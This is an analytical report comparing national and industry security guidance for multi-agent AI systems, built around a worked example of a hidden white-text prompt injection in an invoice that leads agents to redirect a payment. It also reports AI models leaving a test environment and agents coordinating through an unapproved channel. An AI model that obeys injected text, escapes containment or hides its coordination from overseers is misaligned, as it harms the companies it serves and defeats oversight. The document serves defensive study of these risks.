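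The rule on delegation is useful but ambiguous. The agencies would forbid agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". Read literally, this might allow an unapproved delegation that has a time limit and a record. The agencies more likely mean that every delegation needs approval, an expiry time and a record of who granted permission to whom. A tester needs to know which reading is right, because an unapproved delegation with a timer and a record would pass only under the literal reading.

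A recorded grant chain could also help enforce the employee's 10,000-euro limit. The record would show that the employee asked the orchestrator, which then asked the payment agent. For the limit to hold, the payment software must read the record and apply the lowest limit in the chain, a step the agencies do not include.

Their three example roles closely match the agents in the invoice system. The orchestrator has the same name, the invoice reader is the "Reader", and the payment agent, which acts on the outside world, is the "Actuator". These roles do not stop the white-text attack, because each agent stays within its role during the attack.

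### Which advice would stop the poisoned invoice

The order to pay the attacker would pass checks based on signatures, registries and role boundaries. A second agent that compared the order with company policy might also accept it, since companies sometimes pay suppliers who have changed banks. Having agents validate each other's outputs is also a doubtful defence, because peer review did not reliably help the programming teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

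Source references would help more, because they could work like the marks in taint tracing. They work best if ordinary software adds them, because a model that has read the white text may also give a false source.

The advice on human approval would probably protect the company best. The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agents, must decide which actions need approval. If the company requires approval for changes to bank details, the order will wait for approval however harmless it looks. The clerk also needs to see more than the orchestrator's summary, which would only repeat the attacker's story.

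### General advice and its readers

General advice has advantages here. The guidance has to suit defence ministries, electricity companies and software vendors in five countries. It names neither MCP nor A2A, so a new version of either protocol does not make it obsolete. The agencies also say that standards are immature and that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate agent security reliably. Exact figures might therefore suggest more certainty than the agencies have.

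In *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, the research and advisory company Forrester supports the guidance and expects wide adoption. It compares the guidance with Australia's Essential Eight, a set of basic security measures. Forrester also has a commercial interest, because AEGIS is its own framework for putting such advice into practice. The need for another framework suggests that the guidance leaves a lot of work to its readers.

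Engineers often can't tell whether their company has followed the advice. To set "strict boundaries" at handoffs, for example, one company might filter out suspicious words, another might allow only three fields in a message, and both could report that they comply. The agencies also don't say what to do first. A small team that spent half a day on each of the 108 recommendations would need 54 working days, and might finish the easy ones long before it reached the handoff that could lose money.

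Published commentary leaves it unclear how much of the guidance concerns groups of agents. The law firm Reed Smith says it focuses on systems in which multiple agents work together, but the agencies define an agentic system as having one or more agents. The British agency's summary, a blog post that New Business reprinted, mentions that agents can create sub-agents but gives no advice on messages or delegation between agents, and it omits most of what is in the table above.

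The agencies could have made the advice on handoffs testable, without tying it to a protocol, by telling developers to list the fields each agent may accept from each of the others and to reject everything else. A hospital and a bank would write different lists, but a tester could send either system a forbidden field and check whether the system rejects it. The guidance has to suit many readers, which justifies letting each organisation write its own lists but not omitting the rule.

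Agents from other organisations are harder to manage. The agencies recommend using trusted sources and a registry, which would help a repair shop find its parts supplier's genuine agent. They do not explain how the shop should limit what that agent can ask for or how the two companies should share logs. Australia's industry department has since published a framework on this subject. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) deals specifically with agents that work across organisational boundaries.

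### The NSA on messages and tasks in MCP

On 20 May, the NSA released *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a technical document on that protocol. It is more specific than the joint guidance and covers two of the guidance's weak points: what one agent accepts from another, and whose authority a task carries.

The NSA warns of "unverified task propagation", in which a task moves between MCP servers or agent components without a proper check of its origin, scope or intent. MCP does not define how to tie a session to an identity and has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. So if an employee may approve only up to 10,000 euros, the developer has to find another way to pass that limit to a bank's software.

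The document also describes the pattern behind the white-text attack. The NSA advises organisations to treat every output as untrusted input to the next step, even if it comes from a component they have already vetted. It suggests filters such as length limits, searches for forbidden words and application-specific rules. The word search has the same weakness as Singapore's. A rule about changes to bank details would work better.

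The invoice company would benefit more from the advice to block or restrict the forwarding of parameters (the values that a program passes to a tool) if their source is unclear or may be a user. The account number in the poisoned invoice is such a value. A tester could put a new number in an invoice and check that it never reaches the bank's software. The amount also comes from the invoice, so the company cannot block every value from an invoice and needs a narrower rule, as it did with taint tracing. This advice can reach degree 4, depending on how precisely a company defines the restriction.

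The NSA also recommends signing messages and adding an expiry time and protection against replay. These measures stop an intruder from resending an old order, but they do not stop the orchestrator from repeating an order by mistake. If the payment agent transfers the money but its confirmation gets lost, the orchestrator might sign a new order with a new number, and the supplier would receive 18,400 euros twice.

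To prevent this, the operation has to be idempotent, meaning that repeating it does not change the result. The NSA points out that MCP does not enforce this directly. The payment software could enforce it by recording the invoice number and rejecting any later attempt to pay the same invoice.

Because the NSA's document addresses the November 2025 version of MCP, some of its criticisms will lapse if the protocol changes. The document is marked as version 1.0, which leaves room for updates. It complements the joint guidance fairly well, but it covers only MCP, not A2A.

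### A channel nobody approved

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an incident in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agency warned that complex interactions between agents make visibility, accountability and oversight harder. It recommended strict controls on interactions between systems and securing communication between agents. This advice reaches degree 2 at most. The agency referred readers to the joint guidance for details.

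In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had approved.

The six agencies had foreseen part of this. They warn of "hidden channels" under "Rogue agents", but in that section the problem starts with a compromised agent, and most of the causes they list are attacks, such as stolen credentials. Elsewhere they warn that agents may find loopholes and that interactions between agents can become risky without an attacker. They never combine these points to describe agents that set up their own channel to complete a task.

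The agencies' recommendations have a similar gap around channels that nobody planned for. A unified log of "all inter-agent interactions" covers only the routes that someone has thought to record. Mutual TLS protects an approved connection, but it does not stop two agents from leaving notes for each other in a shared file. The recommendation that comes closest to the problem is to test whether agents can get around "communication barriers", but the agencies do not say how to run the test.

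Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents with AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency recommends a distinct identity for each agent and networks that deny connections by default where possible. Under this rule, the payment agent could reach the bank and the orchestrator but not an outside website where another agent had left a message. The rule doesn't block messages sent through approved services, so two agents that can edit the same supplier records can still leave text there for each other.

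The agency also wants organisations to be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting their communication with the model infrastructure. Cutting communication is especially useful with several agents, because it works even if the operator has no complete list of them. It also stops every other agent that depends on the same connection, so the invoice company would need a way to pay urgent bills by hand. The agency is still working on formal guidance to replace this advice.

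A company can already test for unapproved channels between agents. It could block every approved channel between two agents, give one a random number, and ask the other for that number. If the second agent answers correctly, there is an unapproved channel to find and close.

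## NIST: a planned set of controls for multi-agent systems, and agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two projects that concern groups of agents, separate from the joint Five Eyes guidance that CISA and the NSA helped write. One adapts NIST's existing control catalogue to AI systems. The other deals with how an agent proves its identity and whom it is acting for.

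NIST's planned controls for multi-agent systems could become the most auditable advice from any government body, but NIST hasn't published a draft for agents. Its project on agent identity has produced useful advice on delegation inside one organisation, but very little on agents from outside it.

### A catalogue with blanks

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 lists about a thousand security and privacy measures, called controls, in 20 families such as access control and incident response. US federal agencies have to use it for most of their systems, and many companies use it voluntarily. Each control has a code, such as AC-6 for least privilege. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, explains how to check each control by examining documents, interviewing staff or testing the system.

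No system needs every control, so NIST also publishes three baselines, starting sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts the controls to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, this can involve selecting controls, modifying them, adding guidance and setting parameter values.

The parameters are blanks in the text of a control. For example, control RA-5 requires an organisation to scan for vulnerabilities but lets it decide how often. In an outline for one of the planned overlays, NIST (2026) suggests scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

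### Two controls applied to a payment order

An overlay for the invoice system might adapt two existing controls to the link between the orchestrator and the payment agent. The following example is not NIST's text.

Control IA-9 (service identification and authentication) requires chosen services to prove their identity before they communicate with users, devices or other services. Control AC-4 (information flow enforcement) requires a system to let information pass only as the organisation's policies allow.

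| | IA-9 | AC-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank in the catalogue | Which services must authenticate | Which policies govern the flow |
| Value in the illustration | Every agent and every tool, each with its own key | The orchestrator may send the payment agent only an invoice number and an amount |
| Test | Send an order in the orchestrator's name with a different key | Send an order that also contains an account number |
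| Result needed to pass | The payment agent refuses it | The payment agent refuses it |
| Effect on the white-text attack | None, because the genuine orchestrator sends the order | Blocks the new bank details |

AC-4 blocks the attack only because of what the company wrote in the blank. If the company had written that agents may exchange whatever information their tasks require, the attack would have succeeded, and an assessor might still have found that the system follows its policy. AC-4 is degree 2 on the four-degree scale when the blank is left open, and degree 4 when it is filled with a list of permitted fields. An overlay can therefore make a big difference without adding a new control, as long as it fills in the blank.

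An overlay can also add controls that the baselines leave out. AC-4 is in the moderate baseline, but IA-9 is in none of the three. An agency that has implemented only the moderate baseline therefore has a rule for what its agents may send each other, but does not yet have to make those agents authenticate under IA-9.

The choice of controls also depends on where the company draws the boundary of its system. If all three agents belong to one system, AC-4 governs their messages. If the payment agent is a separate system, CA-3, the control on information exchange, also applies, and the company has to document the connection and its security requirements in an agreement. CA-3 would also cover exchanges between the repair shop and its parts supplier. The two companies would have to write down what their agents may exchange, but they would decide the content of the agreement themselves.

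### Two missed dates and a new name

NIST published the concept paper for its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project on 14 August 2025. The paper lists use cases for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers (NIST, 2025).

NIST planned to work on one use case at a time and to publish the first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, according to the project's question-and-answer page. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, the kind that forecasts a machine's failure or ranks job applicants. In the outline, NIST rescheduled the first full drafts for April to June 2026. It also put agents last in the order of publication, with single-agent and multi-agent systems together in one volume, NISTIR 8605D. NIST expected to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources".

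In early December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline, with no draft for multi-agent systems or any other use case.

The page's most recent change is to the project's name, which went from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October because of an executive order. President Trump signed the order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents other than statutes, as reported by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI, so the scope of the overlays has not changed.

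NIST did not change its earlier documents, so anyone searching for them needs both names. The catalogue also already uses the new abbreviation, SI, for its "System and Information Integrity" family of controls. Control SI-4, for instance, covers the monitoring of any system, with or without AI.

### How NIST describes a multi-agent system

NIST describes single-agent and multi-agent systems in almost the same words. Both can make decisions and act with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals, and can understand context, reason, plan, adapt and execute tasks. NIST adds that the agents in a multi-agent system work "in concert" and coordinate their actions. The website DHInsights gives company copilots and coding assistants as examples of single-agent systems, and describes multi-agent systems as agents that coordinate to complete complex workflows.

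This description fits the invoice system, but it leaves out agents that don't cooperate. IMDA's refund agent and revenue protection agent work against each other. A compromised agent may only appear to cooperate, and a supplier's agent serves a different company. NIST may cover such cases in the overlay itself, since the description is only a short statement of purpose.

A more recent definition makes the two use cases harder to tell apart. In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, from NIST, NSA and CISA, defined agents as systems that may contain several sub-agents and software that orchestrates them. The whole invoice system could then count as one agent. A company that used this definition to choose between NIST's two cases might pick the single-agent one and miss any controls for messages between agents. NIST makes this mistake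 less likely by planning one volume for both cases.

NIST's plan for choosing controls could leave another gap, because the outline matches controls to the attacks in NIST's own taxonomy for machine learning. This should work for poisoned messages. But the coding teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied missed sepsis patients with no attacker involved, so their failure has no obvious place in a list of attacks.

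### What the identity project is for

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In February 2026, its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a project for agents. The public could comment until 2 April.

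Access systems were designed mainly for people and predictable programs, but an agent may choose its own steps, so nobody knows in advance exactly which permissions it will need. An agent also acts for someone else. If a payment agent uses an employee's password, the bank's log shows only that the employee paid, and an investigator can't tell whether the employee or the agent made the decision.

Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to handle delegation when an agent acts on behalf of someone. They also ask whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. Access is easy to get wrong when several agents are involved. For example, one agent might report how many people work in each department and another the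 total pay of each department. Neither report includes individual salaries, but if a department has only one employee, an orchestrator that combines the reports reveals what that person earns.

The concept paper lists existing standards that the project might use:

- **OAuth 2.0** lets a program obtain a token, a digital permit that allows it to use a service without the user's password. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth to confirm who the user is.
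- **SPIFFE** gives each running program its own cryptographic identity, so the orchestrator and the payment agent would have different ones.
- **MCP** relies on OAuth for permission.
- **SCIM** creates, updates and removes identities across systems.
- **NGAC** expresses detailed access rules and supports delegation.

The list includes no protocol for communication between agents, such as A2A. MCP and OAuth can control the payment agent's access to the bank's software, but the project would still need a way to pass the employee's authority from the orchestrator to the payment agent.

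### From the employee to the second agent

The sequence below shows how a delegated permission could follow that path. NIST has not published this sequence, which combines standards from the concept paper with an OAuth extension called token exchange. As in the earlier examples, the employee may approve payments of up to 10,000 euros.

1. The employee signs in through OpenID Connect and asks the orchestrator to have an invoice checked and paid.
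2. The orchestrator uses its SPIFFE identity to prove to the company's authorisation server which program it is. The server issues a token that names both the employee and the orchestrator. It allows one payment of up to 10,000 euros to the parts supplier and expires after ten minutes.
3. The orchestrator asks the server to exchange this token for one that the payment agent can use. The new token names all three parties and covers only this invoice. The server refuses any request for broader rights than the first token gave.
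4. The payment agent presents the new token to the payment software, which checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the limit. It refuses to pay 18,400 euros.

The token itself contains the limit, so the payment software can apply the limit without reading the history, as it would have to with the recorded grant chain that the Five Eyes agencies recommend. A tester can request a second token with a higher limit than the first, and the system fails the test if the server issues it.

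The token could also stop the white-text attack, even when the payment is within the employee's limit. It permits a payment to the supplier but not a change to the supplier's record, so the payment software would reject the new bank details. This works because the server set the token's rights before any agent opened the invoice. If the orchestrator could later request permission to edit the record and get it automatically, the protection would be lost.

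The attacker could still use a false amount within the limit, because the token proves only that the agent may make the payment, not that the company owes the money.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026 by two of the concept paper's authors, warns against sharing credentials between people or agents. The warning applies to a simpler method that may tempt developers, in which the orchestrator hands its own token to the payment agent. Many tokens work for whoever holds them. If the orchestrator passed such a token to both other agents, the invoice reader could make payments, and the log would list every payment under the orchestrator's name.

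The post mentions several technical remedies. DPoP, an extension of OAuth, makes the holder of a token prove that it has a secret key, so a stolen token is useless on its own. Rich Authorization Requests can describe a permission in detail, down to a single payment. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that the rights can shrink at each step. Transaction Tokens come closest to answering the concept paper's question about delegation.

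Asking a person to approve every step is not a good substitute. The post compares this with attacks in which criminals send so many login requests that the victim eventually approves one. It suggests that people could approve a plan for the agent's actions. In the invoice system, the company could then require individual approval only for departures from the plan, such as a change of bank details.

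A reader commented under the post that work can still drift from what the user originally wanted as agents delegate or change tools, even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Narrow tokens limit this drift in the payment example because "pay this invoice" is easy to turn into a permission. It is harder to write a permission for "find us a better supplier", since the agent might need rights that nobody can list at the start.

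### What followed the concept paper

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. It now reviews feedback continuously, without a fixed deadline. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the draft project description as a later step, so a guide with a working example probably won't appear soon.

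Smaller publications have appeared in the meantime. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, a subject the concept paper had called relevant. A second blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October.

US government agencies also need a way to identify AI agents. In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system for doing this across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Two agencies that wanted their agents to exchange tasks would first have to agree on how the agents should recognise each other.

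Booth and colleagues limit the identity project to uses inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control over its agents, and leave external agents from untrusted sources to possible later work. This is a sensible place to start, but the project's weak point is that it doesn't cover dealings between agents from different organisations, such as a repair shop's agent and a supplier's agent.

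One aim of NIST's broader AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, is for agents to interoperate, so it supports industry standards and open protocols. A common protocol would let the repair shop's agent understand the supplier's agent, but the shop would still not know how much to trust the answers. The initiative therefore does not fill the gap in the identity project by itself.

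The table compares what NIST has published so far with the six problems of the invoice system. It leaves out the general controls of SP 800-53, which apply to any software.

| Problem | NIST's material on agents | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A separate identity and credentials for each agent, for example through SPIFFE | 3 (mechanism) |
| Authority | Rights that shrink along a chain, for example through Transaction Tokens | 3 (mechanism) |
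| Content | Plans to track where prompts and data came from, and questions about prompt injection | 2 (control) at most |
| Spread of failures | Advice on stopping unwanted activity, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents | 2 (control) |
| Reconstruction | Plans to link each action to an agent and a person | 2 (control) |
| Other organisations | Left for possible later work | None |

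### Auditable advice that is not there yet

The argument for waiting for the overlay is that it should make assessments more consistent. In their presentation of the project, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) observed that guidelines for AI security are often very high-level, and that organisations need ones they can assess consistently. An overlay can use the procedures in SP 800-53A, which many auditors already know. Two auditors examining the same invoice system should then reach similar conclusions about AC-4, but they might easily disagree about whether its handoffs have the "strict boundaries" that the Five Eyes agencies recommend.

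The January outline gives some reason to doubt that the finished overlays will be so precise. It adds discussion to all 11 of its example controls, but it sets a parameter value only for the one on vulnerability scanning and changes none of the requirements themselves. The entry on least privilege helpfully states that the principle applies to AI agents, but it then says that organisations "consider" giving unique identities to certain programs. A company could consider this, decide against it, and still pass. These are incomplete examples for predictive AI, so the multi-agent overlay may well be stricter. If it followed the same pattern, however, AC-4 would come with extra discussion but no parameter value.

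Auditing one control at a time can also miss a weakness in the combination of agents, such as the one the white-text attack exploited. The overlay would need at least one test that follows a false statement through the whole chain, from the document to the payment.

The delay has also left organisations that run several agents without a draft to work from, almost 16 months after the concept paper. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency took less than eight months to go from a draft on agents to a final text. The comparison is a little unfair to NIST, because Singapore wrote one addendum while NIST planned five volumes and wanted each to fit a large existing catalogue. But NIST chose to start with predictive AI, perhaps because it is better understood, although many organisations were already deploying agents by then.

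NIST could have published a rule such as "reject any field that is not on the list" as an early draft and refined it later. Putting agents last lets NIST avoid naming specifications that may still change, such as Transaction Tokens, but that is no reason to delay a rule like this one.

Anyone may write an overlay, as Pillitteri and Vassilev point out, so organisations do not have to wait for NIST. The invoice company could start from the moderate baseline, add IA-9, and fill in the blank in AC-4 with its own list of fields. It could also use an existing enhancement of AC-4 to require that a person review every change of bank details. Vendors already sell products that manage agents' identities, so the company would not have to build its own.

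A small company may not have anyone who knows the catalogue well enough to do this. Companies that do will each fill in the blanks differently, so a customer comparing two suppliers' audit reports will have to read both sets of values to learn which system is safer. NIST's overlay would give companies a common starting point, but its use will be voluntary, and organisations may adopt only part of it.

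## Agencies in continental Europe and elsewhere in Asia

Germany and France published joint advice on agents in August 2025, two months before Singapore's first draft. The advice is based on zero trust, a security model in which no component is trusted merely because of its place in the network. The model offers a way to decide what one agent should do with another's output. China started later but has gone further towards binding rules. It has a draft devoted to interactions between agents and plans a mandatory national standard.

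### A shared analysis from February 2025

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, led an earlier joint paper for the Paris AI summit, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025). Its co-signatories include Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Britain's NCSC and South Korea's National Intelligence Service. Canada and Singapore also signed, according to Digital Watch's *France's ANSSI and international partners advocate risk-based approach for secure AI systems*, and so did India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, according to TelecomLive's *Building Trust in AI*. A signature on a joint paper is little evidence of a country's own advice, so the comparison below leaves out South Korea and India, as well as Japan.

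The signatories recommend assessing risks, mapping the supply chain, monitoring continuously and adding safeguards to critical applications. They name these controls without specifying mechanisms, which is degree 2 on the four-degree scale. Mapping the supply chain is harder when agents call other agents. A repair shop, for example, would have to include its parts supplier's agent and the model and tools that agent uses. A2A hides the model and tools, but the shop can at least mark them as unknown.

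### Zero trust between agents

Many company networks used to check users only when they entered, and anyone who got in could reach every system. Zero trust controls access to each system separately. BSI derives it from the assumption that an attacker is already inside the network ("assume breach") and gives every entity only minimal rights, according to NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published*.

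In the invoice system, the payment agent would therefore check the orchestrator's key and permissions on every order, even if both run on the same server. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and the Five Eyes agencies recommend similar checks, but the white-text attack passes them.

In the German-French paper, BSI and ANSSI go further and warn against blindly trusting the outputs and automated actions of a language-model system that may be compromised. The warning is reported in Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025), which mistakenly names the data protection authority CNIL as the French author. Under the agencies' principle, the payment agent should treat a report that originated with the invoice reader as suspect even when every signature is correct.

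A company can turn this into an exercise by assuming that an attacker controls one agent, working out the worst result, and looking for a check that does not rely on that agent. The table shows this exercise for the invoice system.

| Agent under the attacker's control | Worst result without further checks | A check that does not rely on this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | The company pays a false amount into a false account | Ordinary software compares the amount with the contract and the account number with the supplier's record |
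| Orchestrator | The company pays an invoice that does not exist | The payment software asks for the employee's signed request and a stored, unpaid invoice |
| Payment agent | The attacker empties the account | The bank pays only accounts on a list that the payment agent cannot edit, up to a daily limit |

The check on the invoice reader works only if the payment agent can no longer edit supplier records. Otherwise, a false order could change the record first and then pass the comparison.

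The principles of zero trust also conflict when the payment agent must verify an invoice that its minimal rights do not let it open. Ordinary software that can read both documents but cannot make payments should therefore compare them. Some outputs cannot be checked against any record. If an agent reports that a new supplier seems reliable, the company can only limit the consequences, for example by capping the first order.

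### Six principles and no prescribed technology

The full title of the August paper is *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust: Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems*. ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a page that lists the agency's publications, dates it 11 August 2025. The paper is voluntary and has six principles, according to an entry under the same title in a policy database at Universidad de los Andes in Colombia:

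- authentication and authorisation
- restrictions on input and output
- sandboxing, which means running a program in a closed environment
- monitoring, reporting and control
- threat intelligence, or information about current attacks
- awareness among the people involved

ANSSI's notice of the paper (2026) also highlights limited access rights, transparent decisions and human supervision of critical ones.

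In a chain of agents, the principle on input and output applies to every message twice, first as one agent's output and then as the next agent's input. Sandboxing could help against the unapproved channels that agents used in the OpenAI evaluation, if the agents do not share a sandbox.

BSI and ANSSI do not prescribe specific technologies, so their principles are at degree 2. An auditor could fail a company for not restricting its agents' output at all, but not for restricting it badly. The agencies also acknowledge that risks may remain even if an organisation follows every principle.

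A BSI spokesperson said that the office was working on security criteria and best practices for agents, according to osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines*, so more detailed German advice may follow. The article's headline wrongly suggests that BSI had already issued it. Cyberagentur, a German federal agency that funds cybersecurity research, argues that agent systems are security-critical from the outset because they can trigger actions as well as make recommendations. It wants a security architecture for the whole system instead of separate protective tools. Such an architecture would be suited to defending against the white-text attack, in which each agent looks safe on its own.

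### BSI on hidden text

In November 2025, BSI published a guide to evasion attacks, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker uses crafted input to make a model misbehave. The guide is for developers and IT managers who run a ready-made language model, according to Security Affairs' *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*. It covers how to protect a language-model system and doesn't address cooperation between agents, but several of its measures apply to messages between agents.

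The methods of hiding text that the BSI guide covers include invisible font colours, metadata and compressed archives, according to ayedo's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a summary on a company blog. The invoice company could counter invisible font colours by converting each invoice to an image, so that the white text would disappear and the invoice reader would receive only what a person would see. An attacker could then put the same sentence in small grey print, but a clerk who looked at the invoice could find it.

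BSI also lists logs as a way in for attackers, which matters for companies that use one agent to monitor others. A complete log of the white-text attack may contain the white text itself, so the monitoring agent would read it too. The monitor could then overlook the bad payment or, if it could change permissions, do further damage. A monitor that can only raise an alarm is safer.

One of the guide's mechanisms is delimiter-based isolation. Software places markers before and after untrusted text, and the model's instructions tell it to treat everything between them as data. The markers should be random, or an attacker could write the closing marker into a document such as an invoice and add a command after it.

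Delimiters work less well along a chain:

1. Software puts markers around the invoice, and the invoice reader writes a report in its own words. The markers do not carry over to the report.
2. The orchestrator's software can put new markers around the whole report. The orchestrator then knows that the new bank details are data, but it still has to use data from the report to decide what to pay.
3. The orchestrator writes an order. The payment agent's software cannot mark this as mere data, because the payment agent is supposed to carry it out.

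Delimiters can make the first two agents harder to mislead, but their protection ends when a finding becomes an order, which is where the white-text attack does its harm. The company therefore still needs a check before the payment. BSI's measures also include filters before and after the model and minimal privileges for the model's actions. BSI expects these measures to make attacks harder and limit the damage, but does not promise immunity.

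### China's draft on interactions between agents

Chinese authorities published several documents on agents in 2026. On 8 May, the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies released a policy framework that describes coordination among several agents as one of the features that distinguish agents from chatbots, according to AppSec Adventures' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The more technical work comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 has close ties to the Cyberspace Administration, whose deputy director chairs the committee, according to the spring meeting agenda published by SESEC (2026).

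On 1 July, TC260 issued guidelines on deploying and using agents, for individuals as well as organisations. They run from the first assessment to decommissioning, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reports that agents must undergo a security assessment before use. Decommissioning matters in a system of several agents because, if the company replaces its invoice reader but leaves the old one's key valid, anyone who finds the key can send the orchestrator reports that look genuine.

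On 29 July, the committee published a draft specifically on interactions between agents, and between agents and outside tools. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) lists the draft's topics as identity authentication, access control, secure communications, risk management, agent registration and discovery, and tool use. The draft is meant to counter identity spoofing, unauthorised access and "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent generates false information and later agents build on it.

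Most of these topics concern who may connect to what. They address the first two risks better than the third, which requires comparison with a source outside the chain. Judging by its topics, the draft reaches at least degree 2 on identity and authority. Whether it reaches degree 4 depends on details such as which requests an agent must refuse.

The value of registration and discovery to the repair shop depends on how carefully the registry checks applicants. A tester could try to register an agent in the supplier's name without proving any connection to the supplier. If the registry accepts the agent, being registered makes the impostor more convincing.

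According to USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026), the committee published this draft with another on AI browsers, and the two drafts together address tool providers as well as providers of agents and browsers. In the invoice system, the bank is a tool provider, and it can delay a first payment to a new account even if an attacker has misled all three agents.

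The draft has less force than the word "requirements" in its title suggests. It belongs to a series of practice guides. The foreword to another draft in that series, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), describes such guides as technical documents that spread knowledge of standards and offer practical guidance. The public had two weeks to comment, compared with about ten weeks for Singapore's draft. The consultation closed on 12 August, and the committee then began processing the comments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements* (2026).

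China has also approved a project for a mandatory national standard, and the draft guide is similar to it, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*. So companies that offer agents in China have a reason to study the draft even while it remains voluntary.

### ENISA on faster attacks

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published its view on frontier AI in July 2026. The stakeholders it consulted worried that attackers will be able to exploit a flaw before a fix exists, and that AI makes old systems harder to protect. ENISA (2026) plans to expand its recommendations with the member states and align them with a forthcoming European Commission action plan.

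This concern strengthens the case for "assume breach". If the three agents in the invoice system run on the same orchestration software, a single unpatched flaw could expose them all at once. Installing updates promptly would not help until an update existed, but a payment limit at the bank would restrict losses in the meantime.

### Compared with Singapore and the Five Eyes

The table summarises the three documents that are most useful for messages between agents.

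| Document | Status | Most relevant advice | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-trust principles from BSI and ANSSI | Voluntary, August 2025 | No blind trust in the output of a possibly compromised system | 2 |
| BSI's guide to evasion attacks | Voluntary, November 2025 | Filters, delimiters and minimal privileges | 3 |
| TC260's draft on agent interaction | Draft, July 2026 | Authentication, access control, registration and discovery | At least 2 |

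BSI and ANSSI give readers a principle that also applies to situations no list of controls covers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise organisations to fit agents into their existing security model. A company that trusts everything inside its network could read this as permission to let its agents trust each other, although the same guidance calls for authentication on every call between agents. The NSA stated the principle for outputs as clearly as BSI and ANSSI did, but nine months later and only for MCP.

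Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies are better than the German and French agencies at turning principles into engineering rules. A company that starts from the German-French principles has to devise its own rules, such as Singapore's cap on interactions or the Five Eyes agencies' expiry times for delegation.

Singapore's Addendum and the joint guidance differ most clearly from China's approach in legal force, because they let companies choose their controls and a mandatory Chinese standard would not. If that standard prescribed its own form of agent identity or registry, a company with agents in both Singapore and China might have to maintain two identity systems and decide which to trust when an agent in one country hands a task to an agent in the other.

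## Consortium and vendor guidance on the same problems

Industry groups began publishing advice on links between agents before most government agencies did. The first edition of OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a list of threats compiled by the software security community, came out on 17 February 2025. That was almost six months before the German-French principles and eight months before Singapore's draft.

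The industry documents describe individual attacks in more detail than most of the agencies' texts do, and they name the protocols. The A2A specification also contains security features that developers can build into their products. Most of this material helps an agent check who sent a message, and much less of it helps the agent check whether the message is true, which is also where the agencies' advice is weakest.

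### Three threats to groups of agents

Version 1.1 of the list, from December 2025, has 17 threats. OWASP gives readers six questions about their system to help them find the relevant ones. The last question is whether the system relies on several interacting agents. If it does, three threats apply:

- T12, agent communication poisoning: an attacker gets false information into the messages between agents.
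- T13, rogue agents: a malicious or compromised agent operates inside the system, beyond normal monitoring.
- T14, human attacks on multi-agent systems: a person exploits delegation and trust between agents to gain rights or disrupt work.

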